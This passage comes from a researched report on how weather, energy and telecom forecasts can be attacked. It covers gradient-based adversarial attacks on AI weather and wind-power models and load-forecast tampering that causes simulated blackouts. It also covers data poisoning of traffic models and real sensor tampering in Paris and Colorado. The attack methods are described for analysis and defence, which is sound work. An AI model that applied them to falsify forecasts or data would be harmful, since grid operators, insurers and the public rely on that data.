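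For its physics-based ensemble, ECMWF computes 50 of these patterns for each hemisphere outside the tropics, and five more for each of up to six tropical areas. It can also count only the error growth inside a chosen region, much as the GenCast attack measures success only around its target. The tropical patterns target active cyclones (Leutbecher, 2010, *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*), so ECMWF routinely calculates which small errors would most disturb the forecast of a particular storm.

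A singular vector shows how to change a forecast a lot but doesn't specify the result, so it isn't yet an attack. Meteorologists have used closely related calculations to steer a forecast towards a chosen outcome. According to ECMWF, researchers greatly improved some badly wrong forecasts by using these calculations to work back from the weather that had occurred to a better starting analysis. An attacker would work back from false weather instead.

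An attacker could manage without an adjoint model. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) describes a way to find fast-growing patterns in Huawei's Pangu-Weather using only ordinary forecasts. The simplest version adds a small pattern to the starting state in one run, subtracts it in another, and compares the results. Running the forecasts takes up most of the computing time, so the method takes much less computing time with an AI model than with a physics-based one.

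The cost would therefore deter a lone hacker more than a government. The countries whose agencies operate weather satellites, such as the United States, China, India and Japan, also have forecasting centres with supercomputers. They could also run the search on an AI model, which needs less computing power, and use the result to attack a physics-based model. Pu and colleagues showed that this can work when the aim is simply to disturb the forecast as much as possible.

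### How much of the sensitivity is real?

Comparing how fast errors grow is one way to check whether the GenCast attack relies on the atmosphere's own instability. Leutbecher shows maps of the 50 leading patterns for the northern hemisphere on 21 March 2006 and two days later. The peak value, the square root of the energy, rose about sevenfold, from 11.34 to 81.30.

The growth in GenCast looks far greater. At the highest budget, changes of about 0.07 °C produced an average temperature error of 24.6 °C two days later, roughly 350 times as large. But this figure compares a typical change across the whole globe with the error at one target. For a fairer comparison, one can square the changes at all 65,160 grid points, add them up and take the square root. At the start, this gives:

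0.07 × √65,160 ≈ 18 °C

If the false heat covered 25 grid points, the same calculation two days later would give:

24.6 × √25 = 123 °C

That is growth by a factor of about 7, the same as for the singular vectors. If the heat covered 100 points, the factor would be about 14. The comparison is rough because it includes only one variable and assumes a background error of 1 °C. ECMWF also computes singular vectors on a coarse grid that resolves details down to about 300 km, so they miss the faster growth of small features such as thunderstorms. Even so, the comparison shows that the attack doesn't need impossibly fast growth, because it can collect the effects of many tiny changes in one place.

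The size of the final error is more suspicious. In the real atmosphere, errors stop growing once the forecast is no closer to the truth than a random day from the same season. The 100 target sites included tropical cities such as Ho Chi Minh City, where the temperature never gets close to 25 °C above normal. An average error of 24.6 °C therefore almost certainly means that the attack made GenCast forecast weather that can't happen. This argument doesn't apply to the smaller changes that were just large enough to produce a false extreme, because weather that extreme does occur.

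The transfer test also suggests that part of the sensitivity is a fault in GenCast. When Ueyama and colleagues applied the original attack's changes to GraphCast, the typical error outside the target region was about a ninth as large as in GenCast. Two accurate models should have agreed more closely if the disturbance had come entirely from real atmospheric instability. The changes from Ueyama and colleagues' own method kept more of their effect on the target rain, which would be expected if those changes relied more on real weather processes.

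The best evidence that some of the sensitivity is real comes from Pu and colleagues, who took changes they had used in the AI model FuXi and applied them in the physics-based model WRF. For Typhoon Chanthu, both models put the storm more than 1,400 km from its original track after five days, and both developed similar disturbances across the North Pacific.

Those changes were about as large as the errors in a normal analysis, though, and very roughly 14 times as large as the typical changes in the GenCast attack. When Pu and colleagues halved the changes (by cutting the energy limit to a quarter), the storm moved by less than 400 km. The smallest changes they tried were still about a third of the original size. The experiments don't show whether a physics-based model would respond strongly to changes as small as those in the GenCast attack.

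Physics-based models may also resist changes that would affect an AI model, because they need winds, temperatures and pressures that fit together. If someone changes the temperature without changing the wind to match, a physics-based model tends to remove the mismatch, so Ueyama and colleagues' changes might disappear in such a model. Froelich and Engelke found unrealistic temperature and wind patterns in GraphCast's altered hurricane forecasts, which suggests that AI models don't enforce these links as strictly.

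The GenCast attack probably exploits both the atmosphere's instability and faults in the network. Calling attacks on physics-based models "unfeasible" is too strong, because the tools needed for them exist and forecasting centres run those tools every day. But nobody has yet made a physics-based model produce a chosen false forecast with changes as small as those used on GenCast, and the physics in such a model would probably make that harder.

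### Forecasting without assimilation

Assimilation makes an attack harder, but some new AI systems don't use it. Aardvark, presented in 2025, and ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP both make forecasts directly from observations. Imgrund and colleagues point out that with such systems, an attacker could compute the gradient for each reading.

At present, the attacker has to work through two stages. Suppose a forecast changes by 3 °C for every degree of change in the analysis, and K is 0.2. Then each degree of error in the reading changes the forecast by:

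3 × 0.2 = 0.6 °C

The attacker can get the 3 from a published AI model, but K depends on the centre's assimilation system and on which other observations arrive. A model that starts from observations combines assimilation and forecasting, so its gradient gives the 0.6 directly. The attacker would still need to know or guess the other observations, because the sensitivity to one reading may depend on them.

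Mahendran and colleagues note that ECMWF's direct-observation model has a similar architecture to AIFS. They expect the model to make it easier to measure how much each instrument contributes to a forecast, which would help agencies decide which instruments to pay for. An attacker could use the same information to choose which instruments' data to falsify.

It isn't known whether these systems would be easier to fool in practice. Neither Mahendran and colleagues nor Imgrund and colleagues report testing one with false readings. A network trained on many overlapping instruments might learn to ignore a reading that conflicts with neighbouring ones. It might equally learn to rely on an instrument that had always been accurate, and keep relying on it after someone tampered with it.

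Direct forecasting would have a clear advantage after an attack because the false data would soon drop out of its input. ECMWF's prototype uses only the latest 30 hours of observations, so its input would contain no false data 30 hours after the last false reading. In the repeated thermometer example, by contrast, the analysis is 2.36 °C too warm after four cycles. If the station then starts reporting correctly, the error shrinks by a fifth per cycle and is still 0.77 °C after five more cycles.

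## How do corrupted data and bad forecasts affect energy, network and other predictions?

Forecasters of electricity demand, wind power or mobile-phone traffic usually run much smaller models than weather centres, so attackers need to falsify fewer numbers and researchers can study the attacks more easily. Many of these models also take a weather forecast as input, so a false forecast can make their predictions wrong even if nobody has tampered with their other data.

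### Altering the recent past

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, worked out the best possible attack on a simple kind of forecaster. A linear autoregressive model predicts the next value in a series as a weighted sum of the last d values:

xₜ = θ₁xₜ₋₁ + θ₂xₜ₋₂ + … + θ_d xₜ₋d

The one-parameter temperature forecaster from the second section is the case where d = 1. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own predictions as inputs. The attacker changes only the recent values that the model starts from, not its weights, so this is input tampering despite the word "poisoning" in the title.

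The attacker chooses a change, δ, for each of those values:

choose δ to minimise Σ wᵢ (forecastᵢ − targetᵢ)², subject to a limit on δ

The weight w is how much the attacker cares about each day. The limit depends on the situation. A hacker with a network of hijacked computers can add a certain number of false visits to a website each day but can't remove real ones. The owner of a paper mill can distort a forecast of electricity use by turning on heaters or cutting production. Doing so costs the owner money, so a cost replaces the fixed limit.

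In the paper's example, θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −0.6. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the model predicts:

Wednesday = 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4

Thursday = 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1

Suppose an attacker wants Thursday's forecast to be 0, doesn't care about Wednesday's, and can change each past value by at most 0.5. Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

Thursday = −0.35 × Tuesday − 0.3 × Monday

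Both weights are negative, so the best attack lowers both past values by 0.5. Thursday's forecast then rises from −1 to −0.675. Wednesday's forecast moves only from 0.4 to 0.45, so someone checking the next day's forecast would notice little. An attacker who could only add to the past values couldn't raise Thursday's forecast.

Keeping such a model secret gives little protection. An attacker who sees the forecasts for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, and knows Tuesday's value and that d is 2, can solve for both weights.

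Alfeld and colleagues also tried the attack on US natural gas prices from 2014, with a model that forecast ten days of prices from five past values. One attacker wanted price peaks on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips on those days. Each could only raise past prices, by a total of at most two thirds of the height of one peak. The attack produced both peaks and the tenth-day dip, but it didn't reach the fifth-day dip because the attacker couldn't lower past prices.

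The test gave the attacker two advantages. The attacker could see all the past values before altering any of them, whereas someone who falsifies data day by day has to make each change before knowing the next value. The attacker could also alter the prices themselves, even though anyone can look up the real ones. A real trader would more likely misreport something that others can't check, such as the amount of fuel in storage.

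### Half a metre per second of wind

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, attacked two kinds of neural network that forecast wind power eight hours ahead. One predicts a single wind farm's output from its recent output and a series of wind-speed forecasts for the site. The other predicts output for all of Germany from maps of forecast wind speed. The attack could change each forecast wind speed by at most about 0.5 m/s. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error as a percentage of installed capacity.

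| Model | No attack | Random changes | Calculated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wind farm | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| Germany | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |

The national model was more accurate than the single-farm model but far more vulnerable to the attack, probably in part because it has more inputs. Each map has 100 × 85 points, and the model uses five hours of maps for every hour it forecasts, so the attacker can push 42,500 wind speeds in the most harmful direction. The single-farm model uses only a short series of wind speeds and a record of recent output, and the attack did not alter that record.

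Most of the damage came from a fault in the national model, since no real wind turbine is that sensitive. Heinrich and colleagues chose the limit of 0.5 m/s because, according to the power curve of a common turbine, a change in wind speed that small should never alter output by more than 10% of capacity. If the national model had responded as turbines do, its error could have risen from 5.24% to about 15% at most. The power curve makes the fault clear here, whereas with GenCast it was hard to tell a fault in the network from real instability in the atmosphere.

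The single-farm model responded to wind much more like a real turbine. In one example, its forecast didn't closely follow the attacker's chosen pattern until the changes to the wind speeds reached 20 times the normal limit, or about 10 m/s. At that size, the altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the false power forecast, as they should if the model has learned the right physics.

Training the national model on attacked examples cut its error under attack from 46.18% to 7.77%, but raised its error on clean data from 5.24% to 6.22%. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in earlier research on solar power. Calculated changes caused large errors there too, and training against them made the forecasts more robust but less accurate.

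Similar research exists on water. *The Dark Side of Digital Twins* (2025) uses gradients to alter the past consumption or temperature data given to a model that forecasts water demand. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models*, by Yang, Janssen and colleagues (2026), is the closest work to flood forecasting. It deals with reliability more than sabotage. A river-flow model can match past observations and still react badly to a slightly different input, which is dangerous for people who manage dams and flood defences.

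### From a false temperature to a power cut

Grid operators forecast electricity demand, called load, to decide a day ahead which power stations to start. Load depends on temperature, and operators often get temperature forecasts over the internet from an outside company. Someone who alters those forecasts can therefore influence the operators' decisions without breaking into their own systems.

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, traced such an error through a simulated power system. They trained three neural networks on Swiss load data and on temperature forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. The attacker didn't know the networks' parameters but could change each temperature by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C). One version of the attack used the gradient of a substitute network trained on the same data. The other estimated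 the gradient by querying the real network with one temperature slightly raised and then slightly lowered.

The networks' average error rose from between 1.5% and 1.7% on clean data to between 9% and 13% under attack. Temperature changes of 4 °F could lower the load forecast by more than 1,000 MW, in a country that normally uses between 6,500 and 9,500 MW.

Chen and colleagues then used the false load forecasts to schedule seven simulated generators, with a reserve of 3%. Suppose the real load will be 8,000 MW but the forecast is 7,000 MW. The operator needs generators that can supply at least:

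7,000 × 1.03 = 7,210 MW

The next day, the system may be up to 790 MW short. Whether a shortage occurs depends on the sizes of the generators, because the operator can't start only part of a generator. On one simulated day, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW generator off, and the others couldn't meet peak demand.

Over ten weeks of simulated operation, the operator had to cut off some customers (load shedding) on 27% of days with the substitute network and 31% with the estimated gradient. On more than 85% of days, the running generators couldn't change their output fast enough to follow the real load.

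*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, a follow-up by the same group (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), spread the Swiss load over a standard test grid with 14 nodes. With clean forecasts, there was no load shedding on any of the 122 days tested. An attacker who knew the layout of the grid and could change temperatures by 5 °F caused load shedding on more than 100 of those days, and falsifying the forecast for just one node could cause it on more than 40.

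Those numbers are probably too high for a real grid. Real operators can revise the schedule during the day, start fast gas turbines or import electricity, and the simulated operator could do none of these. Requesting thousands of forecasts from a company's model might also attract attention.

### When a small error is enough

After a blackout, engineers reconnect customers in stages, and the few running generators have little power to spare. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated a recovery on a test network with four microgrids, sections that can run on their own generators. They altered the weather data used to forecast electricity demand, planned the recovery from the false forecasts, and checked whether the plan would work with the real demand.

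One microgrid recovered fully. Another failed at the second stage, leaving 81% of its load without power, although the attack changed only four weather values at a time. (The search picks the most sensitive values again at every step, so it may have changed more than four in total.)

At the stage that failed, the plan assumed a load of 2,822 kW, but the real load was 22 kW (0.8%) higher, at 2,844 kW. One stage earlier, the same microgrid had handled an error of 21 kW because the limit on how fast its generators could change their output didn't yet apply.

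An error of 0.8% is only about half the error of the Swiss forecasts on clean data, and the load of a small district is usually harder to predict than that of a whole country. A forecast from untampered data might therefore have ruined the same plan. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecasts would be accurate without an attack, so their result is better evidence that the plan was fragile than that the attack was powerful.

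Kortmann and Cramer traced how errors in forecasts of load, wind and solar power affect a forecast of the German electricity price, and how that in turn affects a factory's electricity costs. A factory that can vary its production saves money by using more power when the price is low. In their simulation, the most flexible factory saved 8.3% of its electricity costs. They judged that a person might overlook changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation in the forecasts. With changes of that size, factories kept about 90% of their savings, so the attack would have cost the most flexible one roughly 0.8% of its electricity bill.

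The attack that produced the largest errors in the price forecast was not the one that cost the factory most. Suppose the real price is €60 in the morning and €100 in the afternoon:

| Forecast | Morning | Afternoon | Error in each | Factory buys in the | Real price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | €60 | €100 | €0 | morning | €60 |
| Both prices too high | €110 | €150 | €50 | morning | €60 |
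| Order reversed | €85 | €75 | €25 | afternoon | €100 |

The factory only needs to know which hours are cheapest, so an attack that moves all of the day's forecast prices up or down together does little harm. Kortmann and Cramer found that an attack designed to invert the daily price pattern caused only a third to a half as much forecast error as one designed to maximise the error, yet cost the factory more. A standard accuracy score can therefore poorly reflect the damage a false forecast does.

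### The missing link

None of these studies covers every step from a falsified instrument to a power cut. Chen and colleagues started with an already altered temperature forecast. Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast but did not study effects beyond the weather forecast. They point out that earlier attacks on renewable energy forecasts assumed direct access to the forecasts or to past generation records. Kortmann and Cramer altered load and wind forecasts directly, though they mention that an attack on other models could have caused the false forecasts.

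It isn't clear that an attack on a weather model could produce the temperature errors needed to mislead a load forecast. The GenCast attack could change a temperature forecast by about 11 times as much as the first Swiss experiment allowed. But the attack on the load forecast chose a separate change for each hour and place, and a weather model might not produce that pattern. A company that sells load forecasts may also combine several weather forecasts, and its staff may correct odd results by hand. The effect on flood forecasts is also uncertain. Imgrund and colleagues removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from a weather forecast, and a flood model that used the altered forecast would presumably have missed the flood, but they didn't run one.

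There is also a reason to think the combined effect could be worse than the separate studies suggest. A single weather forecast feeds many other forecasts, so their errors can coincide. Suppose a false forecast for a winter evening is too mild and too windy. The operator expects 1,000 MW too little demand and 1,000 MW too much wind power, and ends up 2,000 MW short. If the two errors were independent, their typical combined size would be:

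√(1,000² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,400 MW

An operator who planned the reserve on the assumption of independent errors would not have enough.

### Poisoned records of phone traffic

All the attacks so far in this section fed false input to a sound model. In *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2022), Zheng and Li corrupted the model's training instead. Mobile networks forecast traffic to route data around congestion, and they train their models on records from many base stations. Zheng and Li used records of text messages, calls and internet use from 100 places in Milan and 100 in the Trentino region, with one base station for each place. They made 20 stations in each area malicious. Each malicious station knew only its own data and didn't coordinate with the others.

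When the stations sent their records to a central server for training, each malicious station could change any value by up to 20% of the range of its own traffic. The attack needed a fifth of the stations to be malicious, and it raised the trained model's mean squared error by between 28% and 240%, depending on the area, the type of traffic and the neural network. Unlike the backdoors that other researchers have planted in road-traffic data, it was meant to make predictions worse in general.

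Attacks did much more damage in federated training, where the stations send changes to the model's parameters instead of their records. Malicious stations multiplied their changes by 1,000 or more, which raised the error for internet traffic in Milan from 0.11 to 35 million. The operator would notice this sabotage at once, and nobody would use the model.

The trimmed mean didn't prevent the attack. In each round, the server picked 10 stations at random and, for each parameter, dropped the two highest and two lowest values before averaging the rest. On average, two of the 10 stations are malicious, but about a third of rounds include three or more. If three push a parameter in the same direction, one false value survives the trimming, and a value multiplied by 1,000 can ruin the model in a single round.

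Adding a check on the overall size of each station's changes worked much better, because the attackers then had to keep their changes small. With both defences, the error was 0% to 72% higher than without an attack, with the largest increase for text messages in Trentino.

For centralised training, Zheng and Li removed the records with the largest jumps from one time to the next, since real traffic seldom changes abruptly. This lowered the error for internet traffic in Milan from 0.37 to 0.14, close to the clean model's 0.11. But it raised the error for calls in Trentino from 1.14 to 1.54, perhaps because the filter also removed real surges in calls.

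### Which forecasts are easiest to check?

These prediction systems differ in how many independent data sources they have, whether physical laws limit the values their data can take, and how soon people learn the actual outcome.

| Forecast | Independent sources | Check against physics | When the truth arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global weather | Very many instruments, though few operators | Strong: wind, pressure and temperature must fit together | Hours to days |
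| Wind power | Often one weather forecast, plus measured output | Strong: power curves limit the output | Hours |
| Electricity load | Often one weather forecast, plus many meters | Partial: supply must match the total load, but habits also affect demand | Hours to a day |
| Phone traffic | One base station for each place | Weak: sudden jumps are rare but possible | Minutes to hours, from the same station |
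| Gas or electricity price | Public prices, plus reports from traders | None for the price itself | Days for gas, a day for electricity |

A model with many inputs may still depend on a single source. The German wind-power model uses 42,500 wind speeds, but if they all come from one company's weather forecast, an attacker only has to alter one delivery. Weather forecasting does best in this comparison because many separate instruments observe the same atmosphere, so false readings from one will often conflict with the rest.

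Finding out quickly that a forecast was wrong helps only if there is still time to act. A grid operator sees the actual load almost immediately, but a large power station left off the day before may take too long to start. Some control systems can't wait for the actual value at all. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking the meter readings behind an electricity-demand forecast within a limit of 16 milliseconds. One check splits the recent readings in two, forecasts the later part from the earlier one, and compares the result with the recorded readings. Combined with other checks, this gave a detection score (F1) above 0.91 in every test, where 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. Checking the readings and repairing suspect ones took about 8 milliseconds in total on average.

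Such a comparison works less well against an attacker who falsifies both parts consistently. Checks on phone traffic forecasts have the same weakness over longer periods, because the operator tests the forecast against later records from the same base station. If the station keeps reporting false traffic figures in the same way, the forecast will look accurate.

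## Has anyone tampered with the data behind forecasts?

Two farmers in Colorado have admitted tampering with rain gauges, and French prosecutors are investigating suspicious temperature readings at Paris's largest airport. In both cases, money depended on the measurement itself. Nobody has reported that either case changed a forecast.

### Two warm evenings in Paris

Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events, including how warm a city will get on a particular date. Until mid-April 2026, it settled its Paris temperature bets with readings from one station that Météo-France, the national weather service, runs at Charles de Gaulle Airport.

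On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the temperature at that station jumped and set the day's highest reading. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on 15 April the temperature had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and was falling when it rose from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. Bettors wagered about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, and each drew more than double the usual amount for a Paris temperature contract that month.

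| | 6 April | 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the jump | about 4 °C | 5 °C |
| Afternoon temperature | about 18 °C | up to 18.8 °C |
| Highest reading | 21 or 22 °C (accounts differ) | 21.9 °C |
| Winning bets in news reports | $735 won nearly $14,000 | $119 won $21,398; $500 became more than $3,000 |

The $119 bet comes from NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), and the bets of $735 and $500 from DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. The $119 was a bet that the day's high would not be 18 °C. (Other traders presumably expected the afternoon's 18.8 °C to count as 18 °C, or the bet would not have been so cheap.) The price implies that they put its chance of winning at:

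119 / (119 + 21,398) = 0.0055, or about 0.6%

At those odds, anyone who could falsify the reading even once in a hundred tries would have made money on average, leaving aside the risk of prosecution.

A bet on a daily maximum is also unusually easy to rig, because a single brief reading decides it. If a thermometer reads 5 °C too high for 20 minutes, the day's maximum can rise by several degrees, but the day's average rises by only:

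5 × 20 / 1,440 = 0.07 °C

### Suspicion and evidence

Several people noticed the jumps independently. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, alerted Météo-France both times, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, a CNN report by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim. Prediction market traders also questioned the results, as did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who used to work at Météo-France and now runs a company that certifies weather data for insurance policies. He was already watching the station closely because some of those policies depend on the airport's readings.

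The evidence that the readings were false is strong. Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump. Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station, and the agency then filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that the complaint was based partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but has not said what they were. The complaint is for tampering with an automated data processing system, which could mean either heating the sensor or altering its data electronically.

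The hair dryer in many headlines is speculation from online forums, where others suggested a cigarette lighter. Hallali told DL News that a portable heat source held near the sensor for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees and leave no obvious trace.

He also pointed out that the humidity fell abruptly at about the same time, which is what local heating should cause. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so heating air without adding water lowers its relative humidity. Heating it from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C would lower the relative humidity by about a quarter, for instance from 60% to 44%. Altering only the temperature in the data stream would not have produced that drop, though a more careful intruder could have altered both values.

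The evidence against the winning bettors is weaker. The trader who won $21,398 had staked about 20 times their usual amount and later deleted the account. That is suspicious, but a trader following the station's live readings could have bet after the temperature began to jump, without tampering with anything. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a 17 July statement by France's gambling regulator, mentions the investigation but no arrest or charge, and describes the sensors only as possibly hacked.

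### What changed afterwards

On 19 April, Polymarket began using a station at Paris-Le Bourget Airport for its Paris bets. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reports that it did not cancel the disputed contracts or refund the losers. Changing stations removed a suspect instrument, but the bets still depended on a single thermometer.

On 16 July, ANJ ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket's website, mainly because its homepage promoted unlicensed gambling, which French law prohibits. The homepage showed live odds to more than 200,000 visitors from France in June, although Polymarket had barred people in France from trading since November 2024. ANJ found that users were getting around that restriction. It also cited the weather bets as an example of apparent rigging and criticised Polymarket for not verifying its users' identities. Kar-Gupta (2026), in *France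 blocks access to Polymarket website*, also reported the regulator's concern that users could lose a lot of money.

Polymarket (2026) replied that it was surprised by the decision and would challenge the block in the French courts. The block does not stop anyone abroad from betting on the temperature in Paris. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, had already made this point about the earlier ban on trading.

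In February 2026, the regulator ANJ had already warned in *Prediction market platforms* that people who can influence an event they have bet on have a financial incentive to do so. It was thinking of sabotage in sport and violence in geopolitics, but a thermometer is much easier to influence than a sporting or geopolitical event.

If the false readings reached a forecasting centre, they probably had little effect. In the thermometer example from the first section, a reading 5 °C too high would shift the analysis by only 1 °C at that spot, even without neighbouring stations to correct it. Quality control may also have rejected the false readings, and the jump was so short that a reading taken an hour later could have been normal.

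Hallali was more worried about aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's readings directly for take-offs and landings, for choosing runways and for spacing aircraft, so a false value would reach them without first passing through an assimilation system.

### Dry gauges in Colorado

The Colorado case is older, and the courts have settled it. Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, two farmers from Springfield, pleaded guilty to their part in a conspiracy to defraud a federal insurance programme that pays farmers and ranchers when less rain falls than usual. Between July 2016 and June 2017, the conspirators stopped rain gauges in southeastern Colorado from recording all the rain. NOAA owned some of the gauges, which the National Weather Service operated.

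According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, Esch covered rain gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires, or detached the bucket that collects the rain and tipped it over. Jagers usually laid the blade of a disc plough over a gauge in the town of Lamar. FOX Weather's *Colorado ranchers get prison time, millions in fines* also lists pie pans among the covers.

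Rainfall insurance depends on a total, so any rain that a gauge misses permanently lowers the recorded amount. Suppose a policy pays out when a season's rainfall is below 90 mm, and the actual rainfall is 95 mm. Covering the gauge during a single 20 mm storm would reduce the recorded total to 75 mm and trigger a payment without any further tampering.

Jagers received six months in prison and Esch two. The court ordered them to pay a combined $3.1 million in restitution, which is probably a rough measure of what the fraud cost the programme. They also agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil claims, without admitting more than they had in their guilty pleas. A whistleblower had brought some of those claims in a lawsuit filed, judging by its case number, in 2020, about three years after the tampering ended. The whistleblower has since died, and the estate was due to receive about $500,000.

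Missing rain is harder to notice than a sudden jump in temperature. A shower can soak one gauge and miss the next, so a dry gauge beside a wet one may be accurate. Temperature normally varies much more smoothly across a city, so the jumps in Paris stood out.

The prosecutors describe false rainfall records and false insurance claims, but no effect on a forecast. If the Weather Service never corrected the records, however, a local rainfall model later trained on data from those gauges would underestimate the area's rainfall. That would be accidental training-data poisoning, since the farmers were not trying to influence any model.

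### Why attackers prefer the measurement

Falsifying a measurement can pay off immediately. An attacker who wants to change a forecast has to get false data through quality control and assimilation, and the model may still not respond as planned. For a bet like the ones in Paris, changing the forecast as well would reduce the profit. The $119 bet was cheap because everybody expected the temperature to stay near 18 °C. If the attacker had also made forecasters predict 22 °C, other traders would have bought the same bet and driven up its price.

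People have bet on the weather for centuries (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but the sums have grown quickly. At Kalshi, an American competitor of Polymarket, trading on climate and weather grew by 500% in a year and in August 2026 was on course for $1.1 billion a year (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*). That is about $3 million a day, spread over many cities and kinds of weather. An attacker could win only a small part of it, because large bets on an unlikely temperature would move the price and attract attention.

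The headline of Gil's article calls Kalshi's weather markets "nearly impossible to insider trade" because people have so little control over the weather, but people can interfere with the instruments, as the case in Paris suggests. Kalshi has started to use data from The Weather Company to settle some of these bets. This will make them harder to rig if the company combines readings from several stations, since one heated thermometer would then matter less, but not if it passes on a single station's reading.

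Insurance gives farmers and other customers the same incentive. Hallali's company certifies data for parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold, without requiring proof of loss. A customer who would benefit from a particular reading may also own the land around the instrument.

Electricity trading is different, because there a false forecast could itself be worth money. Suppose a tampered forecast predicts too little wind for tomorrow, and the price of electricity for tomorrow rises from €60 to €80 per megawatt-hour. A trader who knows the forecast is wrong sells 500 megawatt-hours at €80. The next day the wind blows, the price falls back to €60, and the trader buys the electricity needed to fulfil the contract. The profit is:

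500 × (80 − 60) = €10,000

The buyers who trusted the forecast bear the loss. No such case is publicly known, but unlike the gambler in Paris, this trader would have a reason to attack the forecasting system.

### Is the threat growing?

In July 2026 four scientists, one of whom works on AIFS at ECMWF, warned that tampering with weather data could grow from petty fraud into a national security problem. They consider the risks manageable for now. They describe a series of increasingly serious attacks, which this section sets out beside the known cases.

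| Attacker | Aim | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| A single speculator | Win a bet by falsifying one station | Paris (suspected) |
| A group of traders | Bias forecasts of wind or solar power to move electricity prices | None |
| A state or a saboteur | Trigger a false disaster warning, or prevent a real one | None |

The Colorado fraud doesn't fit neatly into the table. Its aim was as modest as the speculator's, but a group of people used silicone and farm machinery to falsify several gauges over about a year. So attackers have already coordinated tampering at more than one site, though with crude methods.

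The four scientists are most concerned about subtler tampering, in which someone remotely shifts the readings of many stations by amounts that look plausible at each one. They say this is hard to catch with existing quality controls, and that thorough checks take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on time. They also expect AI to make tampering more dangerous, partly because some experimental models skip assimilation and partly because developers are connecting station data to AI agents that could make decisions during storms without a person checking them. They call for measures including better station security and human oversight.

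They point out that people, not software, caught the tampering in Paris, and describe the discovery as luck. It was only partly luck, because some of the people who noticed had money or professional reputations that depended on that exact reading. Fewer people would watch a remote station that nobody bets on or insures against, though tampering with it would also earn less.

A state might have military rather than financial reasons to tamper with data. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting an enemy's data a plausible military strategy, possibly with profound consequences for civilians who also use data. They note that the US military uses an AI system called Maven in choosing targets, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting systems to support military decisions. According to Hershkovitz's memorandum for INSS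 (2026), poisoning is attractive because corrupted data can enter through public datasets and shared models that the victim chooses to use. A conventional cyberattack usually requires access to a protected system, and propaganda has to reach the people it is meant to persuade.

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that the United States should secretly poison the data behind its adversaries' military AI. Another of the institute's posts, *Year Ahead 2026*, points to a gap in the law of war, which applies once an armed conflict begins and so seldom covers data that a state poisons in peacetime, even if the harm appears during a later war.

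These arguments show that strategists take data poisoning seriously, but they are about military AI and contain little about the weather. A state that corrupted weather forecasts could harm its own, because countries depend on one another's observations. A government with its own satellites could keep accurate data for itself and send false data to everyone else. But if other countries found out, they might stop trusting its data and stop sharing their own, and its forecasts would suffer.

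There are still no recorded attacks on AI weather models. Mahendran and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they knew of such attacks only in theory. The Paris readings came two months later but don't contradict this, because whoever caused them appears to have wanted a particular thermometer reading rather than a wrong forecast from a model.

The lack of recorded attacks is less reassuring if nobody would recognise one. Fraud against a betting site or an insurer leaves a trail of payments and gives the losers a reason to complain. But forecasts miss storms every year without any tampering, so if an attacker altered the data to hide one, meteorologists would probably look for a fault in the model before they suspected the data.

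## How can training be protected against poisoned data?

Developers can make an archive hard to alter secretly, train the model in a way that limits the effect of false examples, and keep clean copies so they can start again. These measures work best against someone who changes good data, and help much less when an instrument was wrong from the start and its readings look normal.

### What hashes and signatures prove

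In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The document recommends several ways to detect unauthorised changes to training data.

The simplest protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If someone changes a single temperature in the file from 10.0 to 10.1 °C, the hash changes completely. A developer can compute the hash of a downloaded archive and compare it with the one the publisher gives. But an intruder who controls the download site can replace both the file and the hash posted beside it.

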